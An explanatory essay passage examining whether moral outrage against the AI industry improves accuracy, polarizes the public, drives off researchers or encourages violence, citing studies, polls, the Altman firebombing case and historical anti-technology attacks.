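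The national figures also depend on whether one includes the water used by power plants. The same laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, as much as about 570,000 Americans use at home at 82 gallons per person per day. With the power plants included, the total equals the home use of 7.6 million people, a little over 2 percent of the population. These totals cover all data centers, not just those for AI, and the industry has grown since.

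The clearest error appeared in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao that is highly critical of OpenAI. Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., and had written a series of essays on AI's water use, noticed that the figure was about a thousand times too high because someone had confused units. Hao publicly thanked him and said she would work with her publisher to correct it.

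By the corrected figure, the data center could still have used about as much water as everyone in the town if it drew the maximum its permit allowed. Residents had campaigned against it for years, and in 2024 Google agreed to redesign the project after a Chilean court partly reversed its permit. The residents' complaint was therefore reasonable, although the most famous statistic about the data center was badly wrong.

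National averages can hide this kind of local problem. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after a long legal fight, because the city had sued a newspaper to withhold the figures as a trade secret. A data center may also need the most water on the hottest days, when other users' demand is also highest.

Some critics responded to the corrections by talking less about the water used per prompt and more about dry towns and secrecy. Others kept repeating old or invented figures. The industry has been no more accurate. In February 2026 Altman called concerns about AI's water use "totally fake" and suggested that data centers no longer used evaporative cooling, which was still common. Google had reported that its operations, mainly data centers, consumed about 8 billion gallons of water in 2024. Altman was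 right that the most extreme claims about individual queries were wrong, but he used them to dismiss the whole subject.

### Do movements punish people who correct them?

Tetlock's research gives some reason to expect that outrage makes people worse at judging the facts. If merely considering a taboo trade-off is an offense, then asking whether an enemy's product is less harmful than everyone believes is also an offense. Kovacheff and colleagues add that people outraged by a violation often think that members of their community who don't demand punishment should be punished too. To people who consider AI evil, someone who says its water use is modest may sound like a defender of the industry.

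Hao's experience does not fit this prediction. She publicly admitted a large error and remained one of the best-known critics of AI companies. But she was already famous and clearly on the critics' side, so a junior campaigner might have had a harder time. People who notice an error and keep quiet also go uncounted, so examples of successful corrections make a movement look more open to correction than it is. Masley's reception is poor evidence either way, because he never belonged to the movement he was correcting.

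Some research suggests that groups accept criticism from their own members more easily than from outsiders. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that Australians reacted less defensively to criticism of Australians when the critic was Australian. A movement could benefit from this by having its own members check its statistics before an opponent does. However, the study tested criticism of a nation's character, and people may react differently to losing their campaign's best slogan.

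There is better evidence, from *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread*, that people judge the spreading of disinformation less harshly when it fits what they already believe. In one of the paper's studies, with 251 participants, those who trusted the government less were more likely to say they would spread false claims that made it look bad. Few members of a movement like this would mind its errors enough to try to correct them, even if nobody were punished for doing so.

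Other people's anger about an error does not seem to make the person who made it more accurate. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) studied people whose misleading social media posts had received a public correction written by other users. The corrections did not detectably reduce the number of misleading posts these people made afterward. An increase in outrage among the replies to the corrected post made no significant difference, though this part of the study was exploratory.

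### The case for outrage as a guide to the facts

Some philosophers reject the idea that anger only gets in the way of clear thinking. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argued that anger can be a fitting response to a real injustice, much as awe can be to something magnificent. A person who learns that a company hid a danger and feels nothing may have missed something about the situation. Her argument defends anger at a real wrong, but it doesn't help people find out whether a wrong took place, which is often what they disagree about in disputes over technology.

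A tendency toward false alarms can also be sensible. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that people evolved to see moral violations too readily, because trusting a cheat used to do more harm than suspecting an honest person. It takes this as a reason to think ethicists moralize AI too much. But the same logic could favor alarm about AGI or an engineered virus. If missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising the alarm whenever the danger is more than about 1 percent likely. This argument only works if false alarms do little harm, and Germany's closure of its nuclear plants suggests they can do a great deal.

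Miller's defense is that a calm warning sounds insincere, and some evidence supports it. Kovacheff and colleagues cite a study in which people who argued from consequences rather than absolute values seemed less moral to others. McLoughlin and colleagues cite evidence that people who express outrage seem more trustworthy. But the review in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* includes a study in which readers became more skeptical of online news that contained angry language, which is how Johannes said he reacts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* also describes research on surveillance technology in which moral and nonmoral arguments were equally good at changing people's views. Campaigners who make their case calmly may therefore lose less than Miller thinks.

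Outrage attracts attention, according to the earlier research reviewed in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), and attention can lead to better information. OpenAI and Google published figures for the water used by a single query only after people had spent two years comparing ChatGPT's consumption to a bottle of water. The companies may have had other reasons, but they had little incentive to measure something nobody asked about. The exaggerated claim may therefore have helped produce the data that refuted it. But this is a risky way to get data, because many people who heard the claim never heard the later figure of five drops.

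People who make or sell a technology also have motives that distort their reasoning. A chief executive who describes his product as harmless stands to gain billions of dollars if the public believes him. Public enthusiasm isn't always well informed either. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it, because it seems magical to them. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* found that emotions, including excitement as well as fear, shape trust in AI more than understanding does.

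If outrage and profit bias people in opposite directions, the resulting errors may partly cancel out in public debate. But a company usually knows how much water or electricity it uses, while its critics have to estimate. Someone in The Dalles who overestimated Google's water use in 2021 could not have looked up the correct figure, because the city was in court to keep it secret.

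## Does outrage divide the public into hostile camps?

Opposite errors can cancel out in public debate only if each side still listens to the other. Miller conceded in 2023 that outrage reinforces tribalism, and psychologists have found several ways it could. But Americans have so far grown more worried about AI without splitting over it by party.

### Moral conviction and compromise

Psychologists measure moral conviction by asking people how far their view on an issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong, usually on a five-point scale. The review *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, 2021) reports that people with strong moral convictions are more likely to regard their view as an objective fact (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues) and to think it holds in every culture (0.44). They also prefer to keep their distance from people who disagree, in both China and the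 United States, and in experiments they sat farther from those people.

The same people also do more for their cause. Skitka cites an analysis of 39,085 responses on 40 issues, in which stronger conviction was associated with more voting and activism, and the link was equally strong on the left and the right. If a campaign mobilizes people by moralizing AI, some of them will therefore probably despise those who don't take part.

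*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) examines how moral conviction affects political bargaining. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, Ryan asked 1,610 people about five issues, including whether to rescue Social Security by raising taxes or cutting benefits. People who saw an issue in moral terms were substantially less willing to accept a compromise on it, even if their opinions were not extreme. How important they found the issue and how much it affected them mattered less. In another study, 1,345 people judged two candidates for Congress who both agreed with them on Social Security, but only one called the issue negotiable. Those who moralized the issue were less willing to vote for that candidate.

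Ryan measured people's convictions and did not create them, so it may be that stubborn people moralize more. If conviction makes people stubborn, though, it could be a serious problem for opponents of AGI. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill requiring independent tests before a company releases a frontier model. Someone who thinks building AGI is evil might oppose the bill because it lets companies continue, and the companies might oppose it because of the tests. The two groups want opposite things, but together they could defeat the bill.

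Refusing a compromise can also be wise. Campaigners against nuclear testing got a partial ban in 1963, after which their movement shrank and the superpowers kept testing underground. But *Moral Dimensions of Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2025) points out that if a law passes without any of the opponents' votes, they can repeal it as soon as they return to power. It also points out that moral concerns make people work for a cause but keep them from talking to the opponents they need to persuade.

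Division can also produce moral conviction. Chantal D'Amore and colleagues surveyed supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump four times around the 2020 election (reported in Dolan, 2024, *New research unravels the troubling link between polarization and attitude moralization*). The final analysis covered 541 people. When they came to see society as more divided, they also saw more malice in what the other side said and felt more anger, contempt and disgust. They then came to see their positions on questions such as mask mandates more as matters of right and wrong. The researchers also found tentative signs that stronger moral convictions led people to see more division later. An issue could get caught in this cycle if it becomes attached to a party, and might avoid it by staying outside party politics.

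### How outrage spreads and how people misread it

Angry posts may mostly reach people who already agree with them. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets.

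The researchers also estimated users' politics from their follower networks, so they could compare retweets by the tweet author's own side with retweets by the other side. The effect of each word was 20 percent larger within the author's side for gun control and 34 percent larger for climate change. The gun control difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no clear difference for same-sex marriage.

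Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned whether moral-emotional words affect sharing. They applied the same method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects such as Covid-19 and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, and in one of those the link disappeared after they adjusted for factors such as the author's number of followers. They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. In five of the six sets, the number of those letters predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words. They argued that huge, messy collections of tweets contain many meaningless correlations.

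Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, responded with a preregistered replication covering 849,266 messages. It found a 15 percent increase in shares per word. Combining 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12 percent, with a likely range of 6 to 19 percent. At 12 percent, a post with three such words would get about 40 percent more shares than one with none. The effect seems to be real, though smaller than the first estimate. There is weaker evidence that the effect is larger within political groups, because that pattern held for only two of the three original topics.

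The target of the anger also seems to matter. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for an issue. For issues of governance, the effect weakened or reversed. Outrage at one AI executive may therefore spread better than outrage at the competition between AI companies, even if the competition explains more of what the companies build.

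People also overestimate how angry others are. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023), researchers contacted Twitter users within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it, on a seven-point scale. Other people then read the tweets and guessed. In three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high on average. Readers did not overestimate happiness in the same way. Those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was only about 0.2. The researchers couldn't fully determine whether readers had misread the tweets or the people who wrote them had sounded angrier than they felt.

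They then built two artificial news feeds from these tweets. The two feeds' writers had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained the tweets whose outrage readers had overestimated most. Among 600 people assigned to see one feed or the other, those who saw the overestimated tweets rated the network's outrage at 5.8 out of seven, compared with 3.5 for the rest. In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the overestimated tweets also thought the network felt colder toward the opposing party, at 16 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" instead of 48. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that the first three studies had accidentally counted some observations twice, but all the effects remained once he corrected this.

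These experiments measured how hostile people believed others were, and did not test whether they became more hostile themselves. A campaign might even benefit at first if residents overestimate their neighbors' anger, because they would be less afraid of being the only ones to act. But AI developers could also come to believe that the public hates them more than it does.

### Have Democrats and Republicans split over AI?

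Moralizing an issue does not reliably split the parties. Headlines about AI became more moralizing after late 2022, yet the gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI closed. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 those shares had risen to 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats.

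Politicians have also crossed party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That October, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. When President Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was one of the most prominent politicians defending the states.

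Data centers have aroused more anger than any other part of the industry, and here too the opposition comes from both parties. In Data Center Watch's first report, about 55 percent of the officials who had publicly opposed large projects were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. A Democratic governor vetoed Maine's pause in 2026, and a Republican governor ordered a pause on new grid connections in Texas.

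This is substantial evidence against the prediction that outrage divides the public by party, but weaker evidence against division in general, because people can also divide along other lines. In a 2025 Pew report, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. That 39-point gap is far larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans.

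The parties do differ on whether they trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. In another Pew survey in 2025, 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. This gap may have more to do with who was president than with AI, but it could affect which laws each side supports.

Agreement between the parties can also disappear. In 1997 Gallup found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. Between those years, politicians and interest groups turned the climate into a party issue. The same could happen to AI if one party's leaders made fighting the industry part of their identity and the other party's leaders defended the industry.

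### Money in the midterms

Donors in the 2026 midterm elections did not treat AI as a one-party issue. The largest group opposed to strict regulation was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed a reported $65 million to its own committees, mostly to elect state politicians friendly to the industry.

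On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded the network it belongs to. By that month, industry opponents of strict regulation had raised or committed more than nine times as much as Anthropic gave. These sums cover what donors had given or promised early in the campaign, not what the groups finally spent.

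Leading the Future and the Public First network each set up one committee to support Democrats and another to support Republicans. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored an AI safety law, while Public First Action's early advertisements supported two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. The donors seem to have expected to need allies in both parties. The largest of these donations in favor of regulation came from a frontier AI company, which suggests that the dispute does not simply set the public against the industry.

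### Miller's speech to the National Conservatism conference

Miller said stopping the reckless development of advanced AI should be a human issue, not a partisan one. He went to the National Conservatism conference in September 2025 because most AI safety campaigners lean left, and he thought they were ignoring potential allies on the right. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and many of the conference's roughly 1,200 registered attendees worked for the administration.

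His speech was about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI vastly smarter than all of humanity. He began with human extinction but spent most of his time on what ASI would do to education, work, marriage and religion if people survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He described most American AI developers as liberal atheists from the San Francisco Bay Area. He urged his audience to treat people who build ASI as traitors to the nation and apostates to the faith, and ended by calling them political enemies.

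One critic agreed that campaigners should appeal to conservatives' values and had expected to welcome the speech, but he thought Miller had gone much further than that. He thought liberals who heard that conservatives hated AI as a leftist, globalist project might decide to support it. They might even take Miller's warnings about what AI could do to conservatives as reasons to build it. The critic suggested telling conservatives that even liberals worried about what chatbots were doing to relationships, and that the two sides agreed on this issue.

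Miller replied that he was looking for arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values. Conservatives care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he talked about unemployment and artificial girlfriends. With liberals, he would talk about how ASI could widen the gap between AI trillionaires and everyone else. He did not think this made AI a conservative cause or a liberal one.

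The critic also disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies wanted users to have their most intimate relationships with AI. The critic thought this was true of Grok's companions but not of most of the industry. OpenAI, for example, had seemed unprepared for how attached people were to GPT-4o. Another reader thought it disrespectful for Miller to talk to conservatives as if he shared their fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but opposed people who wanted machines to replace humanity.

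Tailoring an argument to an audience works best if other audiences don't hear it. Newspapers covered Miller's speech and the conference posted the video online, so liberals could hear the version meant for conservatives, including the part about political enemies.

*Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Monica Gamez-Djokic and colleagues on messages about abortion and immigration. Liberals were less willing to share a message for a cause they supported if it used the conservative moral language of loyalty, authority or purity. Conservatives were about equally willing to share messages for their own causes in conservative or liberal moral language. If people respond the same way to messages about AI, conservative language could lose Miller some liberal support without making conservatives much more willing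 to spread his message.

But the participants mostly said what they would share, and the causes were ones their side already favored, while Miller was trying to persuade people who had not made up their minds. Gamez-Djokic notes that earlier research found arguments are sometimes more persuasive when they appeal to the other side's moral values, which supports Miller's basic approach.

Appealing to conservative values is also different from naming liberals as the enemy. In an analysis of 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, each word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds of a share by 67 percent, much more than each moral-emotional word did. Naming a political enemy therefore attracts attention, but it is probably also the quickest way to make the enemy's supporters stop listening. Liberals have shown no sign so far of warming to AI because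 conservatives attack it, but a single speech is a weak test. The critic's warning would matter more if a party's leaders adopted Miller's language.

### What isolation does to the people who are shunned

If shunning makes AI researchers quit, as Miller expects, the first to go may be the ones who worry most about doing harm.

The best evidence on this comes from the economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber, who used surveys, experiments and labor market data to study work that people consider immoral. They found that such work pays more, and that people with fewer moral scruples are more likely to take it. The higher pay supports Miller's view that moral disapproval makes workers scarcer. But the tendency of less scrupulous people to take such work is a reason to fear what would happen to an AI company that lost its most scrupulous staff.

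Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom would object if a project seemed unsafe. Stigma drives out 15 of these 30 and 7 of the other 70. Losing 22 percent of its researchers may slow the company down, but only 19 percent of those who remain would object, down from 30 percent. Whether the public is safer depends on how much those objections mattered.

Shunning is also less likely to work on people who believe they are doing good. Skitka describes experiments in which people with strong moral convictions publicly held their position even when the majority disagreed. Some AI developers think their work will cure diseases and end poverty, and they may accept losing friends to do what they think is right. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of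 murder. His firm later became one of the main backers of Leading the Future.

Moral pressure can also backfire on people with no strong view. In research that Skitka reviews, psychologists showed people videos of animals suffering in meat production. Many came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, but some came to see it as less of one. But there is some evidence that people with strong moral convictions respond better to moral arguments than to practical ones. A developer who dismisses a warning about costs might still listen to someone who argues that nobody has the right to risk other people's lives without their consent. Shunning developers makes it harder to have that conversation with them.

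People who do stigmatized work also protect one another from the stigma. In *How Can You Do It?* (1999), the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner argued that workers in "dirty" occupations often form close groups that take pride in the job and discount what outsiders think. The staff of an AI laboratory could become such a group, since they are well paid, have much in common and often live near one another.

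There is hardly any direct evidence of either effect among AI developers. Researchers who publicly explained why they quit, such as Jan Leike, have mostly complained about their employers, not about how friends or neighbors treated them. Many developers in San Francisco may encounter public hostility mainly on social media, where they are likely to overestimate how angry the people posting are.

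## Does outrage lead to violence, and does violence help or hurt the cause?

Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. His targets included computer scientists and geneticists. He believed that people had lost control of industrial technology, and he used the bombings to make newspapers print his argument. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) describes him as the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. He lived alone in a Montana cabin at a time when few Americans were angry about computers, so attacks on technologists can happen without public outrage.

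In 2011 a Mexican group that admired Kaczynski sent a parcel bomb that injured two academics at the Monterrey Institute of Technology. The group said it was fighting nanotechnology. The next year, two Italian anarchists shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of a nuclear engineering company, in the leg. A court later convicted both.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious allegations of violence against the AI industry concern an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill him. Prosecutors say he threw a firebomb at Altman's home before dawn on April 10, 2026, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill anyone inside. A gate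 caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

California charged Moreno-Gama with eight offenses, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, and a judge denied him bail. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a July hearing, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had convicted him.

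The evidence suggests that his motive was related to AI. Police say he was carrying a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he had also written about "our impending extinction". He had posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said he was not a member and condemned the attack.

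His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, and had more than one diagnosis. One of the diagnoses could make him eligible for a program that offers treatment instead of prosecution, but in July the defense was not pursuing this. Prosecutors say he had planned the attack for weeks. The judge who refused bail accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill and also cited the lengthy planning. Both accounts can be true, because a person can be psychotic and still plan.

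Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house. They released both while the investigation continued, and neither had any reported connection to Moreno-Gama.

### Threats to officials and damage to buildings

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data center in his district. He had no role in developing AI, but he was easier to find than the people who design the models.

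As opposition to data centers has spread, other local officials have received threats and police have arrested residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). The threats are meant to frighten people, but the arrests are a poor measure of violence because police can arrest someone for refusing to stop talking.

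In September 2026 about ten people attacked a Montreal building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute, and the nearby offices of an AI company. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, describes smashed windows and graffiti, including the words "burn the data centers". The attackers hurt nobody. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Mila was a strange target if the attackers were worried about dangerous AI, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about it.

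These incidents are few, and they have little in common beyond AI. A man who feared human extinction is accused of one, an unknown opponent of a data center apparently committed another, and vandals committed a third. By October, terrorism researchers had taken notice of the violence. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) reviewed it alongside how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

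### Does moral conviction make people accept violence?

The best-known research on this question is *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (2018), by Marlon Mooijman and colleagues. They studied the protests in Baltimore in April 2015, after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died of injuries he suffered in police custody. The researchers trained a program to recognize moral language in millions of tweets. People used more moral language on days when the protests turned violent, and the number of moral tweets in one hour helped predict the number of arrests in the following hours.

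The tweets may not have caused the violence. News of a clash could have led people both to post angrily and to go out into the streets. And arrests measure what the police did as well as what the protesters did.

Mooijman and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they asked people about protests against the far right. Those who saw the issue as a moral one were more willing to call violence acceptable, especially when they believed that many others shared their view.

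Anyone planning a campaign of outrage risks encouraging violence. The crowd at a march can give one resident the confidence to shun the laboratory's director, but it might also convince another that violence is acceptable. Social media could increase this risk by making other people seem angrier than they are.

But calling violence acceptable is very different from committing it. Even with something as minor as telling a stranger to take off his hat, most people who say they would do it don't.

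A 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, quoted by GNET, found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The association could have several explanations. Fear of technology might make people more open to violence. Or people who distrust institutions might both fear what companies are building and doubt that voting will stop them, in which case calming their fears about AI would do little to reduce their support for violence. The study also concerns fear, which usually makes people cautious. Outrage could have a weaker or stronger link with violence.

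Support for political violence in the United States has not risen along with anger at the AI industry. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 adults in which support stayed largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* reports that support had fallen by mid-2026, after months of rapidly growing opposition to data centers. This is good evidence that the backlash against AI has not made Americans in general more violent. It is much weaker evidence about the handful of people who might attack someone, because a national survey could not detect a change in such a small group.

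### Did anyone's words cause an attack?

About half of American adults, well over 100 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI. If ten of them attacked someone over it in a year, that would be fewer than one in ten million. A message that millions of others also heard could not by itself explain why those ten became violent.

A message could still raise the risk. Suppose that, without any campaign, a country would see an average of one attack a year on people who work in AI, and that attacks happen independently of one another. The chance of no attack in a given year is then 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, and the chance of exactly one is the same. That leaves

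1 − 2/*e* ≈ 0.26,

so two or more attacks would happen in about a quarter of all years by luck alone. If angry rhetoric doubled the average to two a year, a year with two attacks would be weak evidence of the change. But the doubling would be real, and somebody could die of it. A few attackers therefore cannot show that rhetoric is dangerous, and a quiet year cannot show that it is safe.

Mental illness makes it harder to tell whether outrage leads to violence. A man in a psychotic crisis may build his delusions from whatever frightening ideas are around him. If he had never read about AI, he might have attacked a politician or nobody at all. Rhetoric could influence whom he attacked without making him more likely to attack, but AI executives and their families would still be in more danger.

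Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that people harmed by AI may turn on whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councilman who approved a data center. Research on political violence suggests that people are more likely to act on a grievance when they can name someone to blame, but he points out that AI often does harm without any one person having decided to do it. For example, a company replaces a worker with software, or an algorithm denies someone a benefit, and the people who designed the system have never heard of the victim.

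Veilleux-Lepage bases the theory on history and has not tested it on a representative set of cases. If it is right, Miller's strategy carries a risk, because a campaign to stigmatize AI developers supplies the names that are otherwise missing. Miller rejects violence, but he cannot control who hears that AI developers are traitors and political enemies.

Veilleux-Lepage also thinks violence becomes likelier when people believe they have no legitimate way to get help. The industry may contribute to that belief. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear AI will disrupt their lives and nothing can stop it. An executive who says this to impress investors tells an unstable listener much the same thing as an activist who says the companies are about to kill everyone.

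### John Sherman and "burn them down"

Campaigners had argued about violent language before the attack on Altman. John Sherman, a video producer who began campaigning on AI after reading an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, was hired by the Center for AI Safety in 2025 as its director of public engagement. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast on which he said people should go to AI laboratories and "burn them down", which he called the "proper reaction" to the race between companies.

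The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Sherman regretted the words. He said he had meant that when people find out companies are risking their lives for AI, the reasonable reaction is to shut it down.

Sherman's explanation is plausible, since he works to persuade ordinary people to make unsafe AI bad for business, and people do talk of burning things down without meaning it. Taken literally, though, his sentence recommends arson, and calling a reaction "proper" expresses approval as well as predicting it. The people most likely to take it literally are also the most likely to do harm. A podcast clip also reaches people who will never see the clarification.

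The dispute is partly about whether a campaign can sound sincere without sounding violent. Yudkowsky's answer was to call for governments to use force. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should agree to limit AI training and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and critics accused him of advocating violence. But a state enforcing a treaty acts openly under rules that others have accepted. An arsonist is accountable to nobody, and arson wouldn't stop the other companies in the race. So someone can think AI could kill everyone and still consistently oppose private violence.

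### What violence does to public support

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected voters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), he found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. Newspapers covered these protests as a civil rights issue, especially when police or mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and congressional speeches focused on crime and public order.

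Violent protests may have happened in places that were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the protests' effect. Riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain. Rain in April should not otherwise affect how people vote in November, so he could compare wet places with dry ones almost as if he had assigned the riots at random. He estimated that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

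The range is wide, and the method fails if wet and dry places differed in other ways that mattered to voters that year. The 1992 Los Angeles riot seems to have had the opposite effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes in the city before and after the riot, and found that support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters. Thousands of people took part in these riots, so voters had more reason to connect the violence with a whole movement than they would after an attack by one man.

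Experiments can isolate the effect of violence more cleanly. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2018) had people read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counterprotesters. When the account described the anti-racists as violent, readers thought them less reasonable, felt less in common with them and supported them less, while support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists made little difference to support for them, because readers already thought badly of them. Violence therefore seems to do the most harm to groups with a good reputation, and many AI safety campaigners believe they have one.

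The same three researchers later studied whether a movement's radical flank, the part that uses more extreme tactics than the rest, helps or hurts support for its moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), they described a moderate animal rights or climate group to 2,772 people and varied what they said about a second, more radical group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not increase support for them.

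The two results are compatible, because violence can damage the group that commits it and still help more peaceful groups in the same movement. But participants in the later experiment were told plainly that there were two groups with different methods, and real news is often less clear. A reader who learns that the man accused of attacking Altman had posted in PauseAI's forum may not remember that he was never a member. For violence to help the cause overall, the moderates would also have to gain more than the whole cause loses, and the experiment measured support for a group, not for a law.

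Some people outside the industry were pleased by the attack on Altman. Transformer quotes jokes and offers of bail money on social media, some posted under real names, and compares them to the admiration for Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Such comments attract attention but don't represent the public. The number of local data center bans kept rising after April, so the attacks evidently didn't discredit opposition to data centers. Most residents at a zoning meeting aren't there because they fear extinction, and few people would hold them responsible for a firebomb in San Francisco.

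### Can attacks frighten an industry into stopping?

Violence could slow a technology without persuading anyone, if it made the work too frightening to do. In 1830 farm laborers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The government hanged 19 people and transported hundreds more to Australia. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labor was cheap, so farmers lost little by doing without the machines.

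In a more recent case, the Basque separatist group ETA killed five people connected with a nuclear plant under construction at Lemóniz in northern Spain, including two of its chief engineers, between 1978 and 1982. The murders halted work, and the plant never opened. But the Spanish government's 1984 moratorium also stopped three unfinished reactors at sites where ETA had killed nobody. Spain had planned more nuclear power than it needed, and the electricity companies were deep in debt.

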